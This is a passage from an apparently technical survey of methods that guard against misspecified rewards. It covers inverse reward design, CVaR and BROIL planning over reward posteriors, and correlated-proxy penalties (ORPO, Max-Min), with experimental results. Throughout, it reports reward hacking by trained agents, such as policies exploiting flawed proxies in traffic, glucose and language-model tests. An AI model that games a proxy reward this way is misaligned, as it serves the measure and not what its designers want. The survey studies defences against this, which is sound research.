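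The experiments compared how often robots touched lava when they optimised the proxy literally and when they used inverse reward design, with either approximation of Z(w). Inverse reward design reduced the share of runs with lava contact in both the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions. In the reward-hacking condition, the robot inferred that weights on either sensor would explain the designer's choice equally well, so it headed for cells that both sensors identified as targets. Results with raw observations were similar, although the robot had no indicator for lava and could only infer that its reward estimates were unreliable on cells with unusual readings.

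All the methods did much worse with classifier features. A test map contains several lava cells, and the classifier has a fair chance of labelling at least one of them a target, which then attracts the literal robot. Inverse reward design has a different difficulty, because it infers a reward that is linear in the raw observations, while the behaviour it has to explain comes from classified terrain, which is not a linear function of those observations. The inference therefore has to find both a linear reward that reproduces the behaviour and the uncertainty around that reward. These results are discouraging because scoring the output of a classifier is a natural way to write a reward function.

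The experiment doesn't show that the robot behaves well overall, because a robot that never moved would touch no lava and get a perfect score. It compared the method only with the literal proxy, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the posterior and how much from the worst-case rule. The experimenters also selected the planner using the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions before reporting results on them, which may have inflated those results somewhat.

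### When the assumptions about the designer fail

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list several limitations. A robot that plans for the worst sample avoids unknown goods as well as unknown harms, and they expected asking the designer questions to be essential. Their inference method explicitly solves planning problems, which is slow in complex environments. It also assumes that rewards are linear and that the prior includes a reward close to the true one. For example, if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would describe what the designer wants.

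A missing feature is worse than an uncertain weight, because no reward function sampled from the posterior can represent the danger. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a related problem in which a robot infers a person's preferences from orders. If the robot's model omits something the person cares about, the robot keeps taking suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely.

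The model also assumes that the designer's errors are essentially random, so it treats a proxy that works badly in training as unlikely. In the grass example, suppose a mistake in the proxy sends the robot across the grass during training, and the designer fails to notice. With β = 5, the posterior probability that the grass has a penalty of 3 falls from 50% to 0.005%. The robot is now almost certain that grass is nearly harmless, and 100 samples from the posterior will almost never include a penalty of 3. A lower β reduces this error, but the robot also learns less from good proxies.

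Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, address proxies that lead to bad behaviour even in the environment they were written for. They say inverse reward design assumes that the proxy leads to near-optimal behaviour, which is not true of the benchmarks they study. For example, a planner rewarded for high average traffic speed may learn to block a highway's on-ramps. Their method keeps the proxy and adds a correction learned from people's comparisons of the current policy's behaviour with a reference policy's. With simulated comparisons, it matched or beat every alternative they tested. They also argue that priors over rewards are hard for people to supply and that learned priors may be brittle. However, their method produces a single corrected reward function, so a worst-case planner has no set of rewards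 to plan over.

The model also simplifies by ignoring the information in the designer's choice of training environment. Designers choose their test maps deliberately, partly to cover what they think matters, as Hadfield-Menell pointed out on AXRP, and a designer who realises that lava has been left out can add it. The robot does still need to know which environments the designer had in mind, because inverse reward design uses the proxy's dependence on the training environment to tell which weights to distrust. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026) also treats the true reward as random and the proxy as an approximation to it, but assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment.

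### Better posteriors

Later work has mostly improved the inference. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment instead of one that works in all of them. It treats the proxies as independent given the true reward, so their likelihoods multiply. A terrain then counts as familiar if it affects the designer's choice of proxy in any one environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds questions for the designer to answer.

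The planning problems inside the inference remained the main obstacle to larger environments. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid solving them repeatedly by working in the opposite direction. They model a distribution over optimal action values, where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The reward then follows in one step:

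r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Their method learns from demonstrations and works on two Atari games from raw pixels. It could in principle be used for inverse reward design, since a proxy reward can stand in for demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training. Researchers have also begun to apply this kind of inference to language models. *The Alignment Auditor* recovers a distribution over the objectives that a model implicitly optimises, and shows that the distribution narrows over successive rounds of evidence.

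An accurate posterior matters more to a worst-case planner than to one that uses the mean, because an overconfident posterior leaves out the samples that should make the robot careful. Bajgar and colleagues tested their method on 100 random 64-cell grids, with demonstrations covering at most 25 cells in each. Their 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier fast method.

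They also compared planning for the posterior mean with planning for the average of the worst 10% of the posterior. The scores below are returns averaged over accurate posterior samples, scaled so that a random policy earns 0 and the best policy earns 100 under the true reward.

| Posterior used for planning | Aim | Expected return | Return in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but slow sampling | Mean | 112.1 | 59.9 |
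| Accurate but slow sampling | Worst 10% | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Fast approximation | Mean | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| Fast approximation | Worst 10% | 89.6 | 49.7 |

With the fast approximation, caution lowered expected return by 17 points and raised return in the worst cases by less than one point. With accurate samples, it lowered expected return by about 4 points and raised return in the worst cases by about 2. Both gains are smaller than the standard errors. Bajgar and colleagues take the gap between the two cautious planners as a sign that the fast approximation is less accurate in the tail of the posterior than at its mean. It is also hard for caution to help in these grids, because the rewards vary from cell to cell and no single terrain is catastrophic, as lava would be.

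## Planning between the average and the worst case

When a planner optimises for the single worst posterior sample, its caution depends on the number of samples. A designer can avoid this by choosing what fraction of the posterior to treat as bad cases. The planner can then look for a policy that does well outside those cases, or one that maximises the average return across them.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

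Under candidate rᵢ, a policy with occupancy frequencies f has value vᵢ = rᵢ·f. The posterior gives each candidate a probability pᵢ, so the policy has a distribution of values. Let τ be the fraction of the posterior that counts as the tail, such as 5%. Value at risk (VaR) is the highest number that the policy's value reaches with probability at least 1 − τ. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average value over the worst fraction τ.

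Suppose again that Detour is worth 2 and Shortcut is worth 5 + w, where w is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. With a 5% tail, Shortcut has a VaR of 2.53 and a CVaR of 1.91, so a planner that maximises VaR takes Shortcut and one that maximises CVaR takes Detour. Drawing more samples makes both figures more accurate but does not steadily lower them. The CVaR planner takes Shortcut whenever the tail is larger than about 5.8%, however many samples it has.

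Both measures account for uncertainty about the reward function, but neither penalises chance variation in the return. Suppose a gamble wins 100 or loses 90 on a fair coin toss, and every candidate reward function agrees on those stakes. Its expected value is 5 under each candidate, so its CVaR over the candidates is also 5. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) studies the risk from chance variation in the return when the reward is known.

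### Why value at risk is hard to optimise

With 100 equally likely samples and a 5% tail, a policy's VaR is its lowest value after discarding its five worst samples. To maximise VaR, the planner has to choose which five samples to discard and then solve a maximin problem for the other 95. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose the five. *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) found that some versions of this problem can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable. The general problem is NP-hard, even when the transition probabilities are known, according to *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty* (Mannor, 2007).

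The two-terrain example shows the difficulty on a small scale. If the robot crosses X with probability p, its values are 4p − 1 and 3 − 4p. With a 50% tail, VaR is the larger of the two, which is 3 at p = 0, falls to 1 at p = ½ and returns to 3 at p = 1. In a bigger problem, such peaks can differ in height, and a search that moves uphill can get stuck at a lower one.

VaR also doesn't measure how bad the tail is. In the three-route table, Shortcut scores at least 5 with probability two thirds, so with a 40% tail its VaR is 5 whether the harmful patch gives −10 or −10 million.

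### The linear program for CVaR

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, showed that a planner can maximise CVaR over a reward posterior with one linear program. They start from a formula that works for any distribution, including a list of samples:

CVaR = max over σ of [ σ − (1/τ) Σᵢ pᵢ max(0, σ − vᵢ) ]

Raising σ by a small amount increases the first term by that amount. It also increases the shortfall of every candidate whose value is below σ, so the second term, which is subtracted, grows by the same amount times those candidates' total probability divided by τ. The difference between the terms therefore rises until that probability reaches τ and falls after that, so the best σ is the boundary of the tail. There, the second term is the average shortfall within the tail, and subtracting it from σ gives the tail's average value.

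The term max(0, σ − vᵢ) isn't linear, but a new variable zᵢ can replace it:

maximise σ − (1/τ) Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ

subject to

zᵢ ≥ σ − rᵢ·f and zᵢ ≥ 0, for every i

f ∈ F

A larger zᵢ only lowers the objective, so at the optimum each zᵢ equals the shortfall. The program adds one variable for σ to ordinary planning, plus one variable and one constraint for each sample. (The standard-form version in the paper's appendix mistakenly adds the last term of the objective instead of subtracting it, which would leave the program with no finite solution.) With τ = 1 the program maximises expected value, and with τ no larger than the smallest pᵢ it is the maximin program for the list. In 2020, a laptop solved a grid with 3,600 states in about two minutes.

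CVaR is also a policy's value against an adversary that can change the candidates' probabilities but cannot raise candidate i's above pᵢ/τ. The adversary minimizes the policy's value by putting as much weight as it can on the candidates with the lowest values, which gives the tail average. CVaR planning is therefore maximin over a polytope of averaged rewards, which makes it tractable.

### Blending the mean with the tail

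A planner that looks only at the tail ignores everything that happens in the other cases. Brown and colleagues warn that this can produce nonsensical caution, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their method, BROIL, maximises a blend:

λ × expected value + (1 − λ) × CVaR

Maximizing the blend is ordinary planning for the mean reward at λ = 1 and pure CVaR optimization at λ = 0. The expected value is linear in f, so the problem is still a linear program.

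In the three-route table, suppose each candidate has probability one third. Detour scores 2 in every case. A pure CVaR planner averages over the worst fraction τ of the posterior. For τ of at least two thirds, Shortcut's CVaR is 18 − 13.67/τ, so the planner takes Shortcut only if τ is above about 0.85. If the planner instead puts weight λ on the mean and the rest on the worst third, Shortcut scores 4.33λ − 10(1 − λ), which exceeds 2 only if λ is above about 0.84.

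The two rules become indifferent between the routes at different weightings of the candidates:

| Rule | Weight on A (harmful) | Weight on B (neutral) | Weight on C (valuable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| CVaR with an 85% tail | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Blend with the worst third, λ = 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Both thresholds depend on the size of the harm. If Shortcut scored −1,000, 5 and 1,008, τ or λ would have to exceed 99.8% for the cautious planners to take it.

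The planner switches from Detour to Shortcut at the threshold and mixes them only there. If it takes Shortcut with probability p, its values are 2 − 12p, 2 + 3p and 2 + 16p. Their order is the same for every p, so the same candidates always make up the tail, and both objectives are linear in p. A designer who wants something in between can maximise expected value subject to a floor on CVaR. If the average over the worst third must be at least 0, the planner takes Shortcut with probability 1/6. The planner does mix when different policies have different worst candidates. In the terrain example, where the robot may cross only one terrain, tossing a fair coin maximises CVaR for every tail smaller than the whole posterior.

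The same program works for regret once the planner has computed the best achievable value for each sample. In the three-route example, a planner that minimises its average regret over the worst fraction τ uses the minimax-regret mixture, which takes Shortcut with probability 4/7, until τ reaches about 58%, and always takes Shortcut after that. The regret version is the less cautious of the two here because it counts the loss from missing a valuable patch.

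### Scoring a policy against the demonstrator

CVaR depends on where each candidate puts its zero, just as maximin does. Brown and colleagues offer a second version that scores a policy by how much better it does than a demonstrator with frequencies h:

r·(f − h)

They call this "baseline regret", although it measures an advantage over the demonstrator, not a loss relative to the best policy. If the planner has only a few recorded demonstrations, it can average their feature totals, apply each sampled reward's weights to those averages, and subtract the result. Constants added to a reward cancel, as they do for Syed and Schapire's apprentice. The subtraction also leaves the planner's choice at λ = 1 unchanged, because the demonstrator's expected value doesn't depend on the planner's policy.

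The subtraction changes which uncertainties count as risks. With linear features, the score is the sum of each feature's weight times the difference between the two policies' totals for that feature. If the planner encounters a feature exactly as often as the demonstrator did, uncertainty about its weight has no effect. Uncertainty about the weight does make it risky to visit a feature that the demonstrator never encountered, or to avoid one that the demonstrator sought out.

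In the three-route example, using Detour as the demonstrator changes nothing, because Detour scores 2 under every candidate. With Shortcut as the demonstrator, Detour's mean score is negative and its CVaR can't be higher than the mean, so the robot takes Shortcut for every τ and λ. (This holds the posterior fixed. Watching a competent demonstrator take Shortcut would also make candidate A less likely.)

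### The 2020 experiments

Brown and colleagues first tested the blend on a machine that ages through four states, in each of which the planner can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low average cost, but the tail of its cost distribution lengthens as the machine ages. The planner had no demonstrations, only 2,000 reward functions sampled from a prior, and the tail was the worst 1%. At λ = 1 it never replaced parts. At λ = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two before it. At values in between, giving up a little expected value greatly improved the tail.

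The second test used a grid of white and red cells with unknown costs. The single demonstration stayed on white cells until it left through an exit, but it started far from the region where crossing red cells would shorten the route. The planner drew 2,000 samples from the posterior and used a 5% tail. At λ = 1, it took the shortcut. At λ = 0, the version scored against the demonstrator avoided red cells completely, while the absolute version crossed one because white cells probably had a cost too and the way round was longer. Whether a cautious planner avoids terrain missing from the demonstration can therefore depend on whether its plan is scored against the demonstrator.

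The baselines were maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which plans without regard to risk, and a linear-programming version of Syed and Schapire's apprenticeship method. The version of BROIL scored against the demonstrator beat both baselines on expected value and CVaR. However, the comparison used the same posterior that BROIL had optimised against, which gave BROIL a large advantage. Brown and colleagues also withheld the signs of the features from the apprenticeship method, so it could only try to match the demonstration's feature totals. It did this by moving partly at random, and often took a long time to reach the exit.

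### Learning the blend by policy gradient

The linear program needs a finite list of states and known transitions. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements with a method they call PG-BROIL. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Score the trajectories under every candidate to estimate each value vᵢ.
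3. Find σ by trying each vᵢ in the CVaR formula.
4. Improve the policy by gradient ascent, giving candidate i a weight of pᵢ(λ + (1 − λ)/τ) if its value is at or below σ, and pᵢλ otherwise.

The policy therefore learns mostly from the candidates under which it is doing badly. Scoring takes extra computation, but the robot needs no extra experience.

Three tests used a known prior over rewards. In a cart-balancing task, the reward was an unknown multiple of the cart's position, and cautious policies stayed near the centre of the track. In a navigation task, crossing a grey region was worth 5 on average but −500 with probability 5%. The robot crossed the region at high λ and almost always went around it at low λ. In a target-reaching task, a robot arm entered an uncertain region less often as λ fell. Training became unstable near λ = 0, and in the navigation task λ = 0.2 gave a better mean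 and a better tail than λ = 0.

Other tests used a posterior inferred from demonstrations ranked by people or by a program. In TrashBot, a robot learned from three ranked pairs that it should collect trash and avoid a grey border. In the second reaching task, the demonstrations never entered a region that sometimes lay between the arm and its target. The table gives averages per episode.

| Method | Trash collected | Steps in grey border | Steps in unknown region | Steps on target |
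|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrated actions | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL (adversarial imitation) | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL (GAIL with an aversion to bad runs) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Planning for the most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Planning for the mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

Planning for the mean reward is the fairest comparison because it used the same kind of posterior. In the reaching task, the posterior's weights for the unknown region ranged from −1 to +1 with a positive mean, so the mean planner often entered it. PG-BROIL stayed out and spent at least as much time on the target. In TrashBot, being on white ground earned about as much as collecting trash under the mean reward. Some samples gave white ground a negative weight, so a planner that hedged across samples had to collect trash. On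 the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and no baseline scored above 1.7.

These gains are probably somewhat overstated. The reported results for TrashBot and Boxing use the λ that worked best, and a separate TrashBot run with the same amount of training spent 2.0 steps in the grey border instead of 0.1. The cart task had seven equally likely candidates and TrashBot had 20, so the 5% tail in each contained only the worst candidate, and those two tests compare blends of the mean and maximin. The gradient formula also gives the worst candidate in the cart task nearly three times its proper weight, because that candidate's probability of 1/7 is larger than the 5% tail.

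### Percentile criteria for Gaussian rewards

Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion maximises the level y that a policy's value reaches with a stated probability, which is VaR planning under another name. It becomes tractable when the posterior is Gaussian. If the rewards have mean μ and covariance matrix Θ, the policy's value is also Gaussian, with mean μ·f and variance f′Θf. The planner then maximises

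μ·f − z √(f′Θf)

where z is 1.64 for a 5% tail. Mannor presents this as a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers handle well. CVaR gives the same formula with 2.06 in place of 1.64, so for a Gaussian posterior the two measures differ only in how heavily they penalise uncertainty. If all the rewards are independent with standard deviation s, the penalty is zs‖f‖. This is the penalty that Gadot and colleagues derived for maximin when a single limit applies to the whole reward vector.

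A percentile can also apply to regret. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) aim for a policy whose value is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a natural definition of reliability, but, like VaR, it ignores how large the regret is when it exceeds ε. Shortcut is the best route under two of the three candidates, so it meets the standard with ε = 0 and δ = ⅓ however harmful the patch is under the third.

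### Other ways to weight the bad cases

CVaR's adversary faces a cap on each probability. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, study an adversary that may choose any probabilities but pays for moving away from the posterior, at a rate β. Applied to a policy's values, this gives the entropic risk measure:

−β log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−vᵢ/β)

A large β gives nearly the mean, and a small β gives nearly the worst case. In the three-route example, the planner now becomes less cautious gradually as β increases. It takes Shortcut with probability β/56 until β reaches 56, and always takes it after that. However, β is in units of reward, so multiplying every reward by 10 makes the planner more cautious. Such a change does not affect CVaR planning.

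Javed and colleagues tried entropic risk because it is smoother than CVaR and might make training more stable, but the results were similar. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR when the posterior has heavy tails, since a single very low sample can dominate the exponential in entropic risk.

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR at every step, taking the tail average over a posterior for transitions and rewards inside the Bellman equation, and proves that repeating the calculation converges. Stepwise CVaR makes planning simple, but on coupled rewards it has the same problem as stepwise maximin, because the tail can contain different candidates at each step. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) proves convergence for a policy-gradient method that covers CVaR and many related measures and treats model uncertainty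 together with ordinary chance.

### Choosing the tail and λ

Researchers usually choose small tails. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) describes 5% as a common choice, and Brown and colleagues say 10% or less is typical where risk matters. Javed and colleagues found that λ had little or no effect in their tests once the tail reached 20%.

The adversary's cap suggests a more principled way to choose. A policy's CVaR is a lower bound on its expected value under any distribution that gives each candidate at most 1/τ times its posterior probability. A designer who thinks the posterior could understate the chance of a bad candidate by a factor of up to 20 should therefore use a 5% tail. Under the blend, the largest factor is λ + (1 − λ)/τ, which is 10.5 for λ = 0.5 and the same tail.

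The tail must also contain enough samples. The worst 1% of 2,000 samples is 20 samples, which gives a rough average. The worst 5% of 20 samples is only one, so the result again depends on luck, which CVaR should prevent. The planner also tends to pick a policy that suits the samples it drew, so its computed CVaR is too high on average. Evaluating the finished policy on fresh samples gives a better estimate.

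The practical way to choose λ is to solve the program for several values, plot expected value against CVaR, and let somebody pick a point. The choice depends on the stakes. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that meets an unknown object on the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unknown floor pattern. The experiments don't suggest a default value, since the reported λ was 0.8 for TrashBot, 0.3 for Boxing and 0.15 for reaching. Designers usually can't copy the method of picking the λ that scores best under the true reward, because they don't know the true reward.

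### When the posterior is wrong

CVaR can give more weight to an unlikely reward function, but it can't add one that is missing from the candidates. In the grass example from the previous section, the designer's unnoticed mistake reduced the probability of a large penalty to 0.005%. Using a 5% tail raises this to at most 0.1%, and 2,000 samples usually won't include the penalty.

The grid experiments by Bajgar and colleagues also show how much return under the true reward depends on the quality of the posterior. Return is scaled as in the previous section, with 0 for a random policy and 100 for the best one.

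| Posterior | Return, planning for the mean | Return, planning for the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate but slow sampling | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Good fast approximation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Overconfident approximation (AVRIL) | −22.2 | 36.7 |

With the accurate posterior, caution made almost no difference to the true return. With the overconfident one, planning for the mean did worse than acting at random, while planning for the tail recovered more than a third of the best possible return. This supports using CVaR to protect against a bad posterior, at least one that is too narrow but still has some spread. The mean planner may have relied on a few states that the posterior overrated, and a tail average discourages such reliance. Even so, improving the posterior helped far more than adding caution to a poor one.

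*RewardUQ* (2026) compared ways of estimating uncertainty in learned reward models and found that the best one varied from case to case. A designer therefore has to check calibration on each new problem, but often has no data for the states where calibration matters most.

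## Worst-case rewards in deep reinforcement learning and language models

The linear programs in the earlier sections need a variable for every state and action, which is impossible when a state is a camera image or a page of text. Deep reinforcement learning instead trains a neural network policy by trial and error, without computing its occupancy frequencies. But one can still run the policy and measure averages over the states it visits. A worst-case rule is therefore usable at this scale if one can solve for the worst reward analytically and express the result in terms of such averages. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) does this for rewards that correlate with a proxy.

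### Rewards that correlate with a proxy

The reward set comes from a definition by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want under some familiar behaviour, such as ordinary human driving. A reference policy represents this behaviour. The proxy counts as correlated if it has a positive correlation with the true reward over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The two rewards can differ by any amount on state-action pairs the reference policy rarely or never visits, which is where proxies tend to fail.

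Liu and colleagues look for the policy with the highest worst-case return over all reward functions that have a given correlation ρ with the proxy and a fixed mean M and standard deviation V under the reference policy. This set is coupled because the correlation is a single constraint on all the visited states together.

Fixing M and V sets a common zero and unit for the candidate rewards by convention. The zero is the reference policy's return, which is the same under every candidate, and the unit is one standard deviation of reward over that policy's visits. Liu and colleagues show that the best policy is the same whatever M and V are, so they set them to 0 and 1. This result requires every candidate to have the same M and V. If the rewards under which an unknown patch is harmful also had a larger spread, the adversary would favour them and the best policy could change. One cannot tell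 from the proxy, or from its correlation with the true reward, whether those rewards have a larger spread.

### The worst reward in closed form

Let μ(s, a) be the share of its discounted time that the policy spends on a state-action pair, which is the occupancy frequency multiplied by 1 − γ, and let μ₀(s, a) be the reference policy's share. The constraints on the rewards are averages over μ₀, but the policy's return is an average over μ. A change of measure expresses both as averages over μ₀. With L = μ/μ₀,

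Σ μ r = Σ μ₀ L r = E₀[L r]

where E₀ is the average over the reference policy's visits. Let P be the proxy, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Every candidate then has the form

r = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) N

where N is any function with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that is uncorrelated with P. The adversary controls only N. If p is the policy's average proxy reward, its average reward under the candidate is ρp + √(1 − ρ²) E₀[L N]. The worst N points directly against the part of L that a constant and the proxy can't account for, which is L − 1 − pP. The squared length of that part is χ² − p², where

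χ² = E₀[L²] − 1

is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how much the policy's visits differ from the reference policy's. The worst reward is therefore

r* = ρP − √(1 − ρ²) (L − 1 − pP) / √(χ² − p²)

and the planner maximises

ρp − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − p²)

The first term is the proxy reward, discounted for its imperfect correlation. The second penalises moving away from the reference policy, so here too a worst case over rewards becomes regularisation. Liu and colleagues derive the formula with Lagrange multipliers. Fixing the standard deviation makes the reward set non-convex, but they show that the adversary is minimising a linear function over a sphere, where every local minimum is global.

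In the three-route example, suppose the reference policy takes Stay and Detour 49.5% of the time each and Shortcut 1% of the time. The proxy scores the routes 0, 2 and 5, as candidate B does, and ρ is 0.7. With only three routes, exactly two reward functions satisfy all the constraints:

| Reward | Stay | Detour | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled proxy | −0.97 | 0.90 | 3.70 |
| First candidate | −0.48 | 0.29 | 9.18 |
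| Second candidate | −0.88 | 0.96 | −4.01 |

Shortcut has by far the highest proxy reward, but its worst case is −4.01, compared with 0.29 for Detour. The maximin policy takes Shortcut 4.8% of the time and Detour otherwise, which guarantees a reward of 0.72. The correlation gives little information about Shortcut because the reference policy so rarely takes it.

### What the guarantee requires

If the true reward is in the set, the planner's objective is a lower bound on how much more true reward the policy earns than the reference policy. The bound holds only if the policy stays within the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. On other pairs, the correlation, mean and standard deviation do not limit the reward, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily low. If the reference robot never took Shortcut, any chance of taking it would make the worst case arbitrarily bad, so an exact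 planner would avoid it completely, however high its proxy reward.

Copying the reference policy gives p = 0 and χ² = 0, so the objective is 0. An exact planner therefore never chooses a policy with a negative guarantee. But how useful the guarantee is depends on how good the reference policy is. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues work on several of the same test problems without assuming a good reference policy.

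### The earlier penalty for a single proxy

Laidlaw and colleagues keep the proxy as the objective and subtract a penalty for distance from the reference policy. With the proxy rescaled as above, their method, ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization), maximises

p − √(1 − ρ²) √χ²

They prove that dividing this by ρ gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, measured in standard deviations and under the same condition on unvisited pairs. Liu and colleagues compute the exact minimum over the set, so their bound is never lower. For Detour, their bound is 0.29 instead of 0.25. The two objectives can still produce similar policies. In the robot example, ORPO takes Shortcut 6.1% of the time, compared with 4.8% for maximin.

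Laidlaw and colleagues contrast their penalty with the one usually used in language-model training, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. Small changes in action probabilities can add up over a long run. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step can produce very different glucose levels, and a penalty based on visits to states measures this difference directly. The chi-squared divergence also penalises visits to states that are rare under the reference policy more heavily than the KL divergence does. If a policy spends all its time on a state-action pair that takes up 1% of the reference policy's time, the KL divergence is 4.6 and the chi-squared divergence is 99.

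In 2024, Laidlaw and colleagues ran tests on the glucose simulator with the cost of treatment as the proxy and the patient's health as the true reward. Training on the proxy alone gave a true return of −599,000, compared with −72,600 for the reference policy. Adding the action-based KL penalty gave −73,400, and adding the chi-squared penalty on visits instead gave −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. They used the true return to choose the strength of each penalty, which a designer normally can't do.

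### Estimating the ratio

Both methods estimate the ratio L with a discriminator, a second neural network trained to distinguish the current policy's visits from the reference policy's. Its output estimates log L. Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO code barely trained this network. In the traffic simulator, its loss stayed at about 1.4, the loss of a network that always outputs a probability of one half. The ratios used for the 2024 results were therefore probably inaccurate, although the penalty still helped. Training the discriminator properly increased the time for a glucose run from about 7 hours to 37.

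### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues call their method Max-Min and tested it in five environments, each with a flawed proxy:

- **Traffic.** The proxy rewards speed, while the true reward depends on commuting time.
- **Pandemic.** The proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns.
- **Glucose.** The proxy measures the cost of treatment, and the true reward measures health risk.
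- **Tomato.** A robot waters plants in a small grid, and the proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- **Language model.** The proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the truth.

The baselines were ORPO, ORPO with a properly trained discriminator, and, for the language model, an ensemble of reward models. The table gives true returns, where higher is better.

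| Environment | ρ used by Max-Min | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO, better discriminator | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 |
| Glucose (thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 |

Neither method is clearly better on true return. ORPO did better in three environments and Max-Min in two. The worst-case returns, in standard deviations, differ much more:

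| Environment | ORPO | ORPO, better discriminator | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | −1.5 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| Language model | −1.84 | – | −0.10 |

These figures leave out state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, because including them would make the worst case unbounded. In Tomato, ORPO with the better discriminator has the higher worst-case return, but it visits such pairs about three times as often as Max-Min. With these pairs included, Max-Min would have the higher worst-case return only if one could be worth less than about −13,500 standard deviations.

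Every worst-case return in the table is negative, while the reference policy has a worst-case return of zero by construction. Training therefore did not find the maximin policy in any environment, and the theorem did not guarantee that the Max-Min policies would beat the reference policy. They did beat it on the one true reward in each test, but this is weaker evidence than a guarantee.

The estimates are also rough. For one fixed Traffic policy, Liu and colleagues report a worst-case return of −2,795 at ρ = 0.1 and −22 at ρ = 0.9. Given the first figure, the formula implies that the second should be about −1,220. The estimated divergence probably varied widely between evaluations. The large gaps between Max-Min and ORPO in Traffic and Pandemic may well be real, but their exact sizes are unreliable.

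### Choosing the correlation

Max-Min needs a value for ρ, which the designer usually doesn't know. Liu and colleagues trained policies at nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and say they selected the one with the best worst-case return. This avoids using the true reward, but each policy's worst case was computed at its own ρ. A higher ρ leaves the adversary less freedom, so the same policy gets a higher worst-case return if its proxy reward is above the reference policy's. The selection can therefore favour a high ρ even when the proxy doesn't deserve that much trust. In Glucose they selected 0.9, which had a true return of −48,200, although the policy trained at 0.8 had −33,300. In Tomato they used 0.4, which ranks only seventh of nine on worst-case return but has the highest true return.

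Across Traffic, Pandemic, Glucose and Tomato, Max-Min earned less true reward than the reference policy at 23 of the 36 settings, which is reward hacking by the definition above. In Pandemic and Glucose, this happened at every ρ up to 0.6. A low ρ should make the planner cautious, because the penalty then far outweighs the proxy. Training in those two environments also started from the reference policy, so these failures probably come from the optimisation and the estimated ratios rather than the maximin rule itself.

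A better way to choose ρ is to measure it. If people can score a sample of the reference policy's state-action pairs, the designer can compute the correlation between their scores and the proxy, and a confidence interval for it. With 100 independent pairs and an observed correlation of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.79. Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end for extra caution.

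### Adding known features

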